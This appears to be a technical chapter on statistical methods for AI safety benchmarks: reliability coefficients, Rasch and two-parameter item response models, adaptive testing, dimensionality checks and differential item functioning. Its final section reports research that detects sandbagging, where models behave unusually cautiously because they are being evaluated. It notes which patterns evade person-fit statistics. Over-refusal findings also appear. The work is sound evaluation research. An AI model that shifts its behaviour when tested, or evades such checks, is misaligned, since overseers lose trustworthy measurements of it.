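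New items also need to come from new source material. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) examines safety benchmarks that combine text and images, in which several cases share a situation, meaning the same query, image or source item. For the median model, the shared situation accounted for 27 to 55 per cent of the score variance, depending on the benchmark, even after removing the effect of the safe or unsafe label. If the correlation within a situation were 0.4 and each situation had four cases, 100 cases would count as about 45 independent ones.

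Whether the choice of items counts as error depends on the claim. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider set of questions the benchmark represents. For accuracy on the benchmark itself, the items are fixed and only run-to-run variation counts. Zhou and colleagues found that treating all 495 runs of a model as independent gave an interval about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the same 99 problems.

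### Measuring models or measuring items

A reliability coefficient is always defined for an object of measurement, which is whatever the scores are supposed to tell apart. In the fictional matrix, the coefficient for models is 127.8 / (127.8 + 155.6/4), or 0.77, and the coefficient for items is 344.4 / (344.4 + 155.6/4), or 0.90. With four models and four items, the scores distinguish items more reliably than models because the items differ more. The gap is much larger in Kishore's simulated data, where the same variance components give one rating a coefficient of 0.74 for distinguishing good writing from bad but only 0.18 for distinguishing strict markers from lenient ones.

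We may therefore learn little about models from a high published reliability. Anand notes that earlier applications of the theory to language models took the item as the object of measurement, which assesses the quality of annotations. Reliability also depends on what counts as a "system". Over half of the variance between Anand's systems on MT-Bench came from their prompt configurations, and the single-judge ceiling fell from 0.60 to 0.40 when the models themselves were the object.

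Gringras gives an example from safety evaluation, treating five models as the objects of measurement and benchmarks and scaffolds as sources of error. The coefficient for a combined safety score was 0.25, with an interval from 0 to 0.88. The interaction between model and benchmark made up 58.8 per cent of the variance, so a model that was relatively safe on one benchmark was often relatively unsafe on another. Tripling the benchmarks to 12 and doubling the scaffolds to eight would raise the projected coefficient only to 0.51. Five models are too few for a firm conclusion, and dropping the sycophancy benchmark raised the estimated coefficient to 0.58. Still, the result does not support approving or rejecting a model on the combined score.

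Judging models against a fixed threshold is harder still. If a company will release any model with an average unsafe rate below 20 per cent, item difficulty no longer cancels out, because a different set of four items might have been harder for every model. Adding the item variance to the error lowers the coefficient for the fictional models from 0.77 to 0.51. Psychometricians call this stricter version the dependability coefficient.

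None of these coefficients shows that the judges are right. When Anand moved from ten items and one judge to 50 items and nine judges on a set of article summaries, reliability rose from 0.71 to 0.96, but the rank correlation with human experts rose only from 0.60 to 0.71.

### A variance share is not an effect

The threat in item 4 raises D's unsafe rate from 40 to 90 per cent. If half the scenarios in a test contained the threat, it would add 625 to the variance of D's rates. If only one in 100 did, it would add about 25. The effect on D is 50 points in both tests, which differ only in how often the threat appears.

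Lewontin (2006) objects to the whole method in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, an essay on human genetics first published in 1974. He calls the analysis of variance "local" because its results depend on which genes and environments are common in the population. A trait can have a heritability of 1, meaning that genes account for all the variation, and a simple change of environment may still alter it completely. Similarly, differences between models could account for nearly all the variance on a safety test, and a new system prompt might still make every model safe. A factor that accounts for little of the variance can also have a large effect in a particular case. In Gringras's experiment, the choice of scaffold accounted for 0.5 per cent of the variance in outcomes, yet it moved one model's score on one benchmark by 47.5 points.

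Lewontin shows that holding a source of variation constant can increase the total variance, so a component doesn't measure how much variance would disappear if its source were fixed. The fictional matrix gives an example. The sixteen rates have a variance of 500 around their average. Using item 4 alone removes all variation between items, but the four models' rates then have a variance of 650, because the models differ most on that item.

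The causal effects in crossed data are differences between cells, such as D's 50 points. A variance share depends on both the size of those differences and the mix of models and items in the test, so it can change a lot when the mix changes. When Anand kept only the ten current frontier models, the models' share of the variance fell from 4.5 to 2.8 per cent on the same MT-Bench questions.

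## Fitting an item response model

A variance component describes a whole set of models and items, whereas item response theory gives each model and each item its own numbers and uses them to predict each response. On a safety test, a pass is a response that the judge labels safe, and a model's ability is its tendency to pass. Ability in this sense is not skill, so a model that refused every request would have a very high ability on a benchmark of harmful requests.

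### The Rasch model

The Rasch model places abilities and difficulties on one scale. For a model with ability θ and an item with difficulty *b*,

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *b*))

The log-odds of passing an item are θ − *b*. A model with ability 1 has a 0.73 chance of passing an item of difficulty 0, a 0.5 chance at difficulty 1, and a 0.27 chance at difficulty 2.

The formula has a term for the model and a term for the item but none for their interaction, so editing an item should shift every model's log-odds by the same amount. The threat in item 4 shifted D's log-odds far more than the others', so no single increase in difficulty fits all four models. To see D's reaction, an evaluator has to compare the predicted responses with the actual ones.

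Where the Rasch model does fit, comparisons between models no longer depend on the items. If two models have abilities 2 and 1, the odds of a pass are e, or about 2.7, times higher for the first on every item, because the difficulty cancels when we divide one model's odds by the other's. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, the chapter of the textbook that derives this result, also proves that a model's raw total contains everything the data can reveal about its ability. Suppose a model passes *S* items, and let *y*ᵢ be 1 for a pass on item *i* and 0 for a failure. Multiplying the probabilities of its responses gives

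P(all responses) = e^(θ*S* − Σ*y*ᵢ*b*ᵢ) / Π(1 + e^(θ − *b*ᵢ))

In the likelihood, the ability θ and the responses appear together only in the product θ*S*, where *S* is the total score. Two models with the same total on the same items therefore get the same ability estimate, whichever items they passed. Multiplying the item probabilities to get the likelihood assumes that responses are independent given the ability and the difficulties, which can fail when several items share a source text or a prompt template.

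Stanford AIMS Lab also proves the converse, that among models in which only the difference between ability and difficulty matters, only the Rasch model has this property. Someone who reports an average and believes that the pattern of passes and failures adds no information has therefore assumed the Rasch model, perhaps unknowingly.

### Letting discrimination vary

The two-parameter model adds a discrimination *a* for each item:

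P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−*a*(θ − *b*))

For the model with ability 1, increasing the discrimination from 1 to 2 raises the chance of a pass from 0.73 to 0.88 on the item of difficulty 0 and lowers it from 0.27 to 0.12 on the item of difficulty 2. An item with a discrimination near zero has almost the same pass rate at every ability.

Ability now depends on a weighted total, Σ*a*ᵢ*y*ᵢ, in which each pass counts in proportion to the item's discrimination. If four items have discriminations of 2, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5, a model that passes only the first two has a weighted total of 3.5, and a model that passes only the last two has a total of 1. The first model gets the higher ability, though both pass half the items. Jo and Wilson note that two models with equal accuracy can differ in this way under item response theory. Difficulty doesn't enter the weights, so the theory gives extra credit for hard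 items only between models that answered different items, although people often describe it as doing so in general.

Letting discrimination vary between items does not solve the problem with D. B and D have identical rates on items 1, 2 and 3, so a perfect fit to those items would give them equal abilities and predict equal rates on item 4. In practice, the software would lower D's ability a little and give item 4 a high discrimination, because item 4 separates D from everyone else. D's particular reaction to the threat would then look like a property of the item.

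Rivera and colleagues compared both models on their eight benchmarks. Discrimination varied about tenfold between items within every benchmark, and statistical tests rejected equal discrimination on all eight. They also tried a model with a guessing parameter, which sets a minimum pass rate, such as the 25 per cent that random guessing earns on a four-option question. This model improved the fit on only one benchmark, and by only one of their two measures.

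Some psychometricians would keep the Rasch model anyway and remove the items that don't fit it, because with unequal discriminations, a one-unit increase in ability changes the odds of success by different factors on different items, so the scale has no common unit. Others reply that removing items discards information about which items separate models. In safety tests, removal is also risky because an unusual scenario may be the one the evaluator most needs. A small pool is a better reason to prefer the Rasch model, since discrimination is much harder to estimate than difficulty.

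### Fixing the origin and the unit

Only the differences between abilities and difficulties affect the predictions. If we add 10 to every ability and every difficulty, each predicted probability stays the same. In the two-parameter model, the probabilities also stay the same if we double every ability and difficulty and halve every discrimination. These versions all fit the data equally well, so the analyst has to choose an origin and a unit.

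The usual scale gives the reference pool an average ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A model with an ability of 1 is then one standard deviation safer than the pool's average, and the same model would get a different number in a safer pool. No value on the scale marks a model as safe enough. Abilities from two separate fits are comparable only if the fits share enough items or models to line up their scales.

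CAISI, the AI evaluation centre at NIST, reports scores on a version of the Rasch scale, in units that resemble chess ratings. In its May 2026 evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, which used 35 models and 16 capability benchmarks, a 200-point difference meant three times the odds of solving a task. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so Opus 4.6 should solve about three in four tasks of the difficulty that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) defines the unit as 400 points for ten times the odds, which is nearly the same. The scale's zero is arbitrary, so a score of 1,000 does not mean a model is twice as capable as one that scores 500.

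### Joint, marginal and Bayesian estimation

Abilities and difficulties can't be observed directly, so the analyst has to estimate both from the same responses. Joint estimation treats them all as fixed unknowns. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) describes the usual cycle. The software holds the item parameters constant and finds the best ability for each model, then holds the abilities constant and finds the best difficulty and discrimination for each item. It rescales the results and repeats the cycle until the estimates stop changing. The final estimates may not be the best solution. Without some constraint, a model that passes every item gets an infinite ability estimate.

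Marginal estimation fits the item parameters before it estimates each model's ability. The analyst assumes a distribution of abilities, usually a normal one, and averages the probability of each model's responses over it. The software then looks for the item parameters that make the observed responses most probable. *Microstate Response Model* (2026) approximates the average with 41 points along the ability scale and describes the normal distribution as a working assumption that an analyst can replace.

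In Bayesian estimation, every unknown has a prior, a distribution that expresses which values are plausible before anyone sees the data. The result is a range of plausible values for each ability and difficulty. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) fits a Rasch model this way to repeated runs, using the number of passes and the number of attempts. The analysts drew samples in four independent chains, each with 1,000 warm-up steps and 1,000 retained samples, and checked that the chains agreed. Evaluators of agent scenarios could use the same set-up, since seven passes in ten runs is more informative than a single pass or fail.

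With thousands of models and a moderate number of items, the three methods would usually give similar answers. AI evaluations rarely have thousands of models, so the assumed distribution and the priors can matter a good deal.

### When the fit changes the ranking

If every model has answered every item and the Rasch model holds, the fit ranks the models exactly as their raw totals do. The fit still provides item difficulties and standard errors, but anyone who wants only a ranking can use the totals.

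The two-parameter model can rank models differently from their raw scores, though on real safety data it seldom moves them far. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fitted it to six safety benchmarks and found rank correlations of 0.97 to 1.00 between ability and the plain share of safe responses. They see it as useful mainly for separating models at the top of the scale. On the Anthropic Red Team prompts, 67 of 77 models had safety scores above 95 per cent, but their abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Models with scores of 95.7 and 99.9 per cent differed in ability by almost five units.

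That extra resolution depends on very few responses. With 1,000 prompts, a score of 99.9 per cent means one unsafe response, and the log-odds of a safe one are 6.9. Two more unsafe verdicts would lower them to 5.8, but would lower the log-odds at 95.7 per cent by only 0.05. Ability estimates from the fit stretch the top of the scale in a similar way, so an evaluator should read the disputed responses before reporting that one nearly perfect model is much safer than another.

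Missing data is a stronger reason to fit a model. Suppose B had taken only items 1 and 2 in the fictional matrix, and C only items 3 and 4. Both would have an average unsafe rate of 15 per cent, although C is safer than B on every item. A took all four items, so B and C can each be compared with A. B is 10 points less safe than A on the two requests, and C is 20 points safer than A on the two agent scenarios, so C ranks as safer than B. An item response model makes the same kind of comparison using all the shared items and models at once.

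*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (Kang, 2026) tests this correction on simulations of language benchmarks, drug trials, self-driving systems and security products. When every system had taken every test, averages and a two-parameter fit both recovered the true ranking. In the security simulation, where 67 per cent of the cells had data, the rank correlation between the averages and the true ranking fell to 0.809. One product rose from third place to first, and another that had mostly faced sophisticated attacks fell from second to fifth. The two-parameter fit's correlation stayed at 0.996 or above in all four simulations.

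Kang generated all these artificial data from the same two-parameter model that the method then fitted. The set-up also included weak systems that had faced only easy tests and strong ones that had faced mostly hard tests, with at least 200 trials in every filled cell. Averages did better in the self-driving simulation (0.916) with only 60 per cent of the cells filled, so coverage alone wasn't the problem. The simulations show that the correction works when its assumptions hold and the data are plentiful, but not how often real evaluations meet those conditions.

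The correction also requires overlap between the items that different systems answered. Kang kept at least two items for every system and three systems for every item. Even with overlap, the correction can fail if the reason an answer is missing is related to what the answer would have been. If a provider's filter blocked the most dangerous requests and the evaluator recorded those cells as empty, the model's estimate would reflect only the requests that got through.

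CAISI used the method to fill a small gap of this kind. It ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only some of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark and estimated the full score, 32 per cent, from the fit. Readers would want to know how many tasks the model was run on and how large the margin of error is.

### Few models and many items

Human exams often have thousands of candidates and perhaps a few dozen questions, whereas AI benchmarks have few models and many questions. Spagliardi and colleagues had 29 models for the 11,435 items of SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test. Each model's ability is estimated from thousands of responses, but each item's difficulty and discrimination are estimated from only 29.

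Estimates of discrimination are the least reliable. Suppose four models have abilities of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the two safer ones pass an item of difficulty 0 while the other two fail. The probability of these four responses is 0.26 if the item's discrimination is 1, 0.77 if it is 4, and 0.99 if it is 10. A steeper curve always fits these responses better, so the maximum likelihood estimate of discrimination is infinite. If the four models answered by tossing coins, they would still produce a clean split, with every passing model safer than every failing one, 3 times in 16. Among thousands of items, many of those that look most discriminating will therefore look that way by chance.

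Rivera and colleagues checked for this by randomly splitting their models into two halves and fitting the item response model to each half separately. They took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and measured how much of that discrimination remained in the other. Without priors, the items kept 28 per cent of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38 per cent on HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests. With priors that pulled extreme values towards ordinary ones, they kept 68 and 76 per cent.

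The improvement is large, but the check measures stability, not accuracy. A prior strong enough to force every item to the same discrimination would score 100 per cent, yet the estimates would carry no information about how the items differ in discrimination. Rivera and colleagues report that their priors left most of the estimates unchanged, so this is less of a concern here. Because the halves are random, models from the same family appear in both, and the result may be too optimistic for a model from a new developer. Keeping each family within one half would be a harder test.

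Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) examined the problem on a larger scale in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* They took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks and simulated responses in 18,000 conditions under three item response models. They then compared marginal maximum likelihood, Bayesian sampling, variational inference (a faster Bayesian approximation), and a neural network estimator. The older methods could become impossible to run on large benchmarks. The methods that could handle the size sometimes gave unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few AI models or their abilities were not normally distributed. Safety evaluators can easily end up with such a pool of models, for instance by mixing heavily safety-trained models with models whose refusals have been removed.

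An evaluator can check whether she has enough data with a recovery study. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) took the fitted abilities and difficulties as the truth, computed the probability of every response and drew a new table of passes and failures from those probabilities. It then fitted the new table with the same software, aligned the two scales and compared the recovered values with the original ones. If the abilities are recovered accurately but the discriminations aren't, the evaluator can report the ranking of models and leave the discriminations out. Good recovery doesn't show that the item response model is right for the real data, because the simulated data follow that model by construction.

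### Using answer probabilities

More runs do not solve the shortage of models. Takayama and Shimizu point out that questioning one model repeatedly reduces the noise in its responses but does not add another respondent.

An item response model can use more than passes and failures. On multiple-choice questions, some models expose the probability they assign to each option. An ordinary response matrix would record a 1 both for a model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.51 and for one that gives it 0.99. Takayama and Shimizu instead use the probability itself as a fractional response in the two-parameter model. They combine these fractional responses with ordinary passes and failures from models that don't expose probabilities, so both kinds of model end up on one scale.

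In their simulations, adding models with fractional responses improved the item estimates more than adding the same number of models with binary responses. Adding noisy binary responses to a precise set of probabilities could make the estimates worse, because the method gave every observation equal weight. When they combined two MMLU leaderboards, the estimated abilities differed systematically between the two leaderboards' test procedures. The method assumes that both kinds of response have the same expected value for a given model and item, which may not hold when the test procedures differ.

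In its current form, the method will be of limited use to safety evaluators. Many providers don't release probabilities, and a model that reasons before it answers has no single answer probability that can be computed from the prompt alone. Open-ended requests and agent scenarios have no answer options. The nearest substitute is the share of safe responses over repeated runs, which takes more compute but measures the behaviour directly.

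### Adaptive item choice

Evaluators can also spend their runs on the items that reveal most about each model. The information that an item provides about ability is

I(θ) = *a*²P(1 − P)

where P is the chance of a pass. It is highest when the model passes half the time, and it grows with the square of the discrimination. For a model with ability 1, an item with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1 provides 0.20 units of information. An item with difficulty 1 and discrimination 2 provides a full unit. The standard error of the ability is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information, so ten items of the first kind give a standard error of 0.71 and ten of the second kind give 0.32.

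An adaptive test estimates the model's ability, runs the item that is most informative at that ability, updates the estimate and repeats. Safer models soon face harder items, so every model tends to pass about half of the items it is given. Raw totals are therefore almost useless for judging which model is safer, and only the fitted item response model makes the results comparable.

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, developed the method for capability tests. They estimated item parameters from 102 models, then used six benchmarks to follow six other language models through training. With ten items per benchmark, their method predicted a model's rank on a related benchmark with an average error of 10.1 places, compared with 20.0 for a competing method also using ten. On MMLU, it gave better predictions and smoother training curves than random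 selection while using one-fiftieth as many items. Scoring models by estimated ability improved the predictions, and choosing items adaptively smoothed the curves.

Spagliardi and colleagues applied the same procedure to their six safety benchmarks. In each trial, they left ten models out of the calibration and looked for the smallest number of items that would reproduce those models' full-benchmark ranking with a correlation above 0.90. Where this was possible, choosing items adaptively cut the number needed by at least 80 per cent, and on AIR-Bench 2024 about one item in a thousand was enough. Fixed subsets, which are easier to reuse because every model gets the same items, reduced the number by 80 to 99.8 per cent. Rivera and colleagues found that about ten adaptively chosen items were enough to recover the full score on several benchmarks.

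A correlation of 0.90 still allows many small ranking errors. If the ten models were grouped into neighbouring pairs and every pair swapped places, the correlation would be 0.94. A short adaptive test can sort a varied pool into safer and less safe models, but a company choosing between two close candidates needs more items.

Adaptive tests also tend to select items that separate models from one another, which may not be the items where failure has the worst consequences. If almost every model refuses to help with a biological weapon, an adaptive test will seldom include that request. Evaluators can run a fixed list of critical items alongside the adaptive ones. Adaptive tests also need responses from many earlier models before they can start, so they offer little help with a newly written agent scenario.

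### What NIST recommends

In NIST's report AI 800-3 (February 2026), Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models, some of which are close relatives of the Rasch model. These can give each language model its own ability parameter and treat the questions' difficulties as random draws from a larger population. This suits AI data, which usually have many more questions than models from which to estimate a distribution.

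The researchers tested the approach on simulated data and on 22 frontier models' answers to three capability benchmarks. When the mixed model suited the data, its estimates of accuracy on the wider set of questions were about the same as those from simpler methods, but with narrower confidence intervals. The narrower intervals depend on additional assumptions, so NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, advises evaluators to adopt an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions. For a safety test, those would include the reference pool, any priors, and whether discrimination varies between items.

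The fitted difficulties can also expose problems with a benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, they were only weakly related to the difficulty labels the question writers had assigned. People and language models may find different questions hard, or the writers may have misjudged them. In another comparison, models averaged about 83 per cent both on word problems about tables and on a test of logical fallacies. Their answers to any one question were more consistent on the table problems than on the fallacy test, but their performance varied more between questions.

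## Checking that one safety scale fits the items and the models

Item response software will assign every model a single ability even when the items measure several unrelated things. In the fictional matrix, a single ability would hide that B and D differ only on an agent scenario. Before relying on one scale, an evaluator can check whether one dimension predicts the responses well enough, whether items work the same way for different groups of models, and whether any model's pattern of answers looks improbable.

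### One dimension or several

If one disposition drives all the responses, models that do well on some items should also do well on the rest. Researchers use factor analysis to find the smallest number of underlying variables, called factors, that could produce the correlations between scores.

The ratio between the two largest eigenvalues of the correlation matrix is a quick summary of how well one scale fits. These eigenvalues measure how much models vary along the main direction in which they differ and along the next one. Suppose eight benchmarks all correlate at 0.5 with one another. The largest eigenvalue is 1 + 7 × 0.5 = 4.5 and the others are all 0.5, so the ratio is 9. If the benchmarks instead form two groups of four, with correlations of 0.5 within each group and none between them, the two largest eigenvalues are both 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, so the ratio is 1. An average over all eight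 would then mix two separate dimensions.

Held-out prediction is a more direct test. The analyst hides a random fifth of the responses, fits the item response model to the rest and predicts the hidden ones. Extra dimensions always improve the fit to the responses the analyst used, but they improve the predictions only if they capture a real pattern. The usual measure is log-loss, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the predicted probability of the response that occurred. Lower is better. A log-loss of 0.33 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−0.33, or 0.72.

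### Three factors in eight benchmarks

Rivera and colleagues fitted a separate scale to each of their eight benchmarks and then ran a factor analysis on the resulting ability estimates. The factor analysis could include only the 134 of their 192 models that had a valid score on every item. One factor explained 47 per cent of the variance in the models' abilities, two explained 69 per cent, and three explained 77 per cent.

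The researchers chose three factors, but their criteria did not all agree. One common fit index passed its usual threshold only with three factors, and another never reached its threshold. A comparison with random data supported three factors in one version and two in another. When they fitted the items directly, adding a second dimension improved the log-likelihood of held-out models by 14,718, a third by 6,794 and a fourth by 2,286. They consider "at least two" the safe conclusion.

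| Factor | Benchmarks | Scoring method |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, with OR-Bench-Hard at the opposite end | Language model as judge |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Smaller trained scorers |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching of text strings |

The refusal factor has the clearest meaning. Models score higher on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench when they refuse harmful requests, and abilities on the two correlate at 0.89. Models score higher on OR-Bench-Hard when they answer harmless requests that look harmful, and ability on it correlates with ability on the other two at between −0.67 and −0.77. Models that refuse more harmful requests therefore tend to refuse more harmless ones too.

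In a plain average of these three benchmarks, the OR-Bench-Hard scores partly cancel out the other two. Twenty-five adaptively chosen items recovered that average's ranking of models with a correlation of 0.79. When Rivera and colleagues reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores, the correlation rose to 0.96. The reversed average is easier to estimate because all three scores now tend to rise together, but it measures strictness and gives models higher scores for refusing harmless requests. Anyone who wants a combined safety score still has to decide how many unnecessary refusals are as bad as one harmful answer.

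The other two factor names are less well supported. AdvBench consists of direct harmful requests, so "contextual harm" is an odd label, and Do-Not-Answer tests refusal, not truthfulness. Each factor also coincides with one scoring method (last column of the table), so differences between scorers could explain part of the grouping. Rescoring all the saved responses with a single judge would test this. Scorer differences do not explain the opposition between refusal and over-refusal well, because language models judged both. Rivera and colleagues describe the factor names as summaries that still need validation.

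Each factor needs its own short test. Rivera and colleagues built a 25-item test for each and tried them on models they had left out of the calibration. The rankings correlated with those from the full benchmarks at 0.94 for refusal strictness, 0.83 for truthfulness and 0.89 for contextual harm. Random sets of 25 items gave 0.90, 0.67 and 0.87, so choosing the items carefully helped a lot for truthfulness but very little for contextual harm.

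### Several dimensions in one benchmark

A single benchmark of harmful requests is more likely to be one-dimensional than a suite that deliberately combines refusal with truthfulness, which could hardly be so. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) tested whether a general tendency to refuse dangerous requests could explain scores on HELM Safety, a public leaderboard. Models passed 92 to 94 per cent of the items on three of the four relevant datasets, which left too little variation to analyse. The analysis therefore used only HarmBench, with 81 models, 398 usable items and an average pass rate of 67 per cent.

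HarmBench contains 199 direct requests, 99 requests that come with a longer context and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The best fit with a single ability per model had a held-out log-loss of 0.322. Giving each model a separate ability for each type of request reduced this to 0.258, which raised the typical probability assigned to the actual response from 0.72 to 0.77. The fit with three abilities predicted better than the fit with one in all five random splits of the data. Using seven abilities, one for each harm topic, was only slightly better than using three, with a log-loss of 0.255.

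The study's log-loss for the two-parameter model with one ability makes the case for using several abilities look stronger than it is. The log-loss was 0.470, much worse than the Rasch model's 0.330, probably because the estimation was unstable, since the Rasch model is a special case of the two-parameter model. The conclusion does not depend on this figure, because the Rasch model also improved, to 0.263, when it had three abilities.

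Most of the separation comes from the copyright items. Abilities on direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.785, while copyright ability correlated with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues point out that whether a model reproduces a song depends largely on whether it memorised the song, which has little to do with recognising a dangerous request. Without the copyright items, two abilities still predicted better than one in every split, but log-loss fell only from 0.293 to 0.278. A single score that excludes the copyright items may be good enough for ranking models on dangerous requests.

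### Why MultiJail looks one-dimensional

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, concluded instead that models refuse different kinds of harm mainly through a shared mechanism. They tested 61 configurations of 16 closed models on MultiJail, a set of 315 prompts in ten languages, and ran each prompt ten times. The largest eigenvalue was 7.37 times the next one. On a second benchmark, XSafety, the ratio was 3.31, barely above the threshold of 3 they had set for using a single scale.

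The choice of items explains some of the disagreement. MultiJail has 18 categories of harm but no copyright category, and it isn't designed to measure over-refusal or truthfulness. HarmBench comes much closer to fitting a single dimension when its copyright items are removed. On requests for dangerous help, the two studies have fairly similar results.

They also used different criteria. A high eigenvalue ratio means that one dimension dominates, but a second dimension can still improve held-out prediction by capturing something the first leaves out. On HarmBench, for example, the abilities for direct and contextual requests correlate at 0.785, so their correlation matrix has eigenvalues of 1.785 and 0.215. The ratio is 8.3, higher than on MultiJail, even though separating the two abilities improves the predictions.

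The pool of models may have raised the ratio too. The 61 configurations are 16 models from only five developers, at up to four sampling settings each, and configurations of the same model had almost identical abilities. xAI's Grok models had unsafe rates of up to 28.1 per cent, while no other developer's models exceeded 11.8 per cent. A group of models that does worse on most items makes all the items correlate, which increases the first eigenvalue regardless of finer differences between the other models.

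The number of runs per prompt also affects the ratio. When Zhang and colleagues simulated responses that depended on a single ability, the main component accounted for 24 per cent of the variance with one run per prompt and 73 per cent with ten. They ran XSafety only once, so noise could explain much of its lower ratio. But noise doesn't explain the HarmBench result, because fitting an extra dimension to noise would not improve predictions of hidden responses.

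Zhang and colleagues also checked for correlations between items that their fit had left unexplained. If items about weapons, for example, shared a dimension of their own, models that did unexpectedly well on one should do unexpectedly well on the others. The leftover correlations averaged 0.027 within harm categories and 0.004 between them, far below the usual warning level of 0.2, but an average over thousands of pairs can hide a few closely related items. The order of difficulty of the categories was also only moderately similar from model to model. On a Rasch scale, that order should be the same for every model apart from noise, but many of the categories had such similar pass rates that noise could easily change their order.

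One judge scored nearly all of the MultiJail responses, while each of the eight benchmarks in the larger study had its own scorer. Because the studies also differ in items, models and runs, comparing them cannot show how much each difference matters. The items are the best-supported explanation because Stewart and colleagues changed them while keeping the models and judges the same.

### Items that favour one group of models

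A scale can have one dominant dimension and still contain items that are unfair to some models. Differential item functioning (DIF) means that models from different groups pass an item at different rates even when they have the same estimated ability. Pass rates may also differ because one group is safer overall, so the analyst has to match the models on ability before comparing them.

The Mantel-Haenszel method does this by sorting models into ability bands and comparing the groups within each band. Suppose that 20 models from each of two developers fall into each band, with these results on one item:

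| Ability band | Developer 1: pass | Developer 1: fail | Developer 2: pass | Developer 2: fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 18 | 2 | 12 | 8 |
| Lower | 10 | 10 | 5 | 15 |

In the higher band, the odds of passing are 9 to 1 for developer 1's models and 1.5 to 1 for developer 2's, so the odds ratio is 6. In the lower band it is 3. The method combines the bands by dividing two sums:

pooled odds ratio = Σ(pass₁ × fail₂ / *N*) / Σ(fail₁ × pass₂ / *N*)

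where *N* is the number of models in the band, here 40. This gives

(18 × 8/40 + 10 × 15/40) / (2 × 12/40 + 10 × 5/40) = 7.35 / 1.85 = 3.97

At equal ability, developer 1's models have about four times the odds of passing this item (an odds ratio of 3.97). The natural logarithm of 3.97 is about 1.4, so on a Rasch scale the item is about 1.4 units easier for them. A ratio near 1 would mean that the item is about equally hard for both groups.

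Stewart and colleagues applied the method to HarmBench with three ability bands. They compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic, and closed models with open-weight models. To see how large a ratio chance could produce, they simulated 5,000 response matrices in which no item had DIF. They flagged an item only if its ratio was more extreme than every ratio in 95 per cent of the simulated matrices.

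Closed models passed 77.6 per cent of the items and open models 50.7 per cent, but comparing the two groups flagged no items. The closed models were safer across the whole set of items, so matching on ability removed the difference. The OpenAI and Anthropic models had nearly equal averages, 86.6 and 88.9 per cent, but comparing them flagged 13 items. When the researchers matched models separately on direct, contextual and copyright requests, only one flag remained. With a second method, based on logistic regression, the number of flags fell from 17 to two.

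One explanation is that averaging produced the flags. Two models may get the same total from different types of request, so models matched on the total may still differ on copyright requests, for instance.

But the finer matching would also hide a real difference between developers. Suppose one developer trains its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text and another doesn't. Their models will differ on many copyright items when matched on overall refusal, and those items will be flagged. Matching on copyright ability would remove the flags, because that ability is estimated from the same items and already reflects the effect of the training.

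The weaker flags suggest that some differences remain. A separate 5 per cent cutoff for each item would flag about 20 of the 398 items by chance. Stewart and colleagues found 94 when they matched on the single score and 50 when they matched within the three types. Fifty is still more than twice the number expected by chance, but models from one developer share much of their training and are not independent, which could inflate the count. With only 11 Anthropic models spread over three bands, the method also has little power to confirm a difference on any one item.

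Evaluators need to read an item with DIF before removing it, because one developer's models may have misread an ambiguous phrase or learned to help with a particular kind of attack.

### Models with improbable answers

DIF analysis compares groups on one item, while person-fit analysis, named after human test-takers, examines one model's results across all the items. A model that fails easy items and passes hard ones has an improbable pattern of results, even if its total score is ordinary.

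Suppose a model with ability 0 attempts four items with Rasch difficulties of −2, −1, 1 and 2. Its chances of passing them are 0.88, 0.73, 0.27 and 0.12. The probability that it passes the two easy items and fails the two hard ones is 0.41. The probability of the reverse pattern is 0.001, about 400 times lower. Both patterns have two passes, so they give the same ability estimate.

A common person-fit statistic compares the log-likelihood *L* of the actual responses with what we would expect from a model of that ability:

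*l*_z = (*L* − expected *L*) / standard deviation of *L*

In the example, *l*_z is 0.9 for the ordinary pattern and −4.5 for the reversed one. Large negative values are suspicious.

Rivera and colleagues used this statistic to look for sandbagging, which here means changing behaviour on a test so that the score misrepresents the model. They told models to be unusually cautious because they were being evaluated, either on every HarmBench item or only on some. They set the cutoff to flag 10 per cent of ordinary models.

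| Where the model changed its behaviour | Flagged by person-fit |
|---|---|
| One category of harm | 90 per cent |
| Items that contained a cue | 97 per cent |
| Every item | 35 per cent |

Each row covers about 30 runs. Selective caution produces a mixture of unusually safe and ordinary answers that doesn't match any single ability level. Uniformly cautious answers mostly look like those of a safer model. Under two of the three instructions the researchers tried, the statistic flagged only 18 to 20 per cent of the uniform runs.

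Comparing a model with its own earlier results can fill this gap. Uniform caution raised the estimated ability by a median of 1.69 units, and a 40-item test flagged 84 per cent of these runs because the estimate was too far from the model's previous ability. The two checks together caught between 94 and 97 per cent of runs in each of the three conditions. An evaluator testing a new model has no earlier estimate to compare against, and if a model had always been cautious during tests, its earlier estimates would also be misleading.

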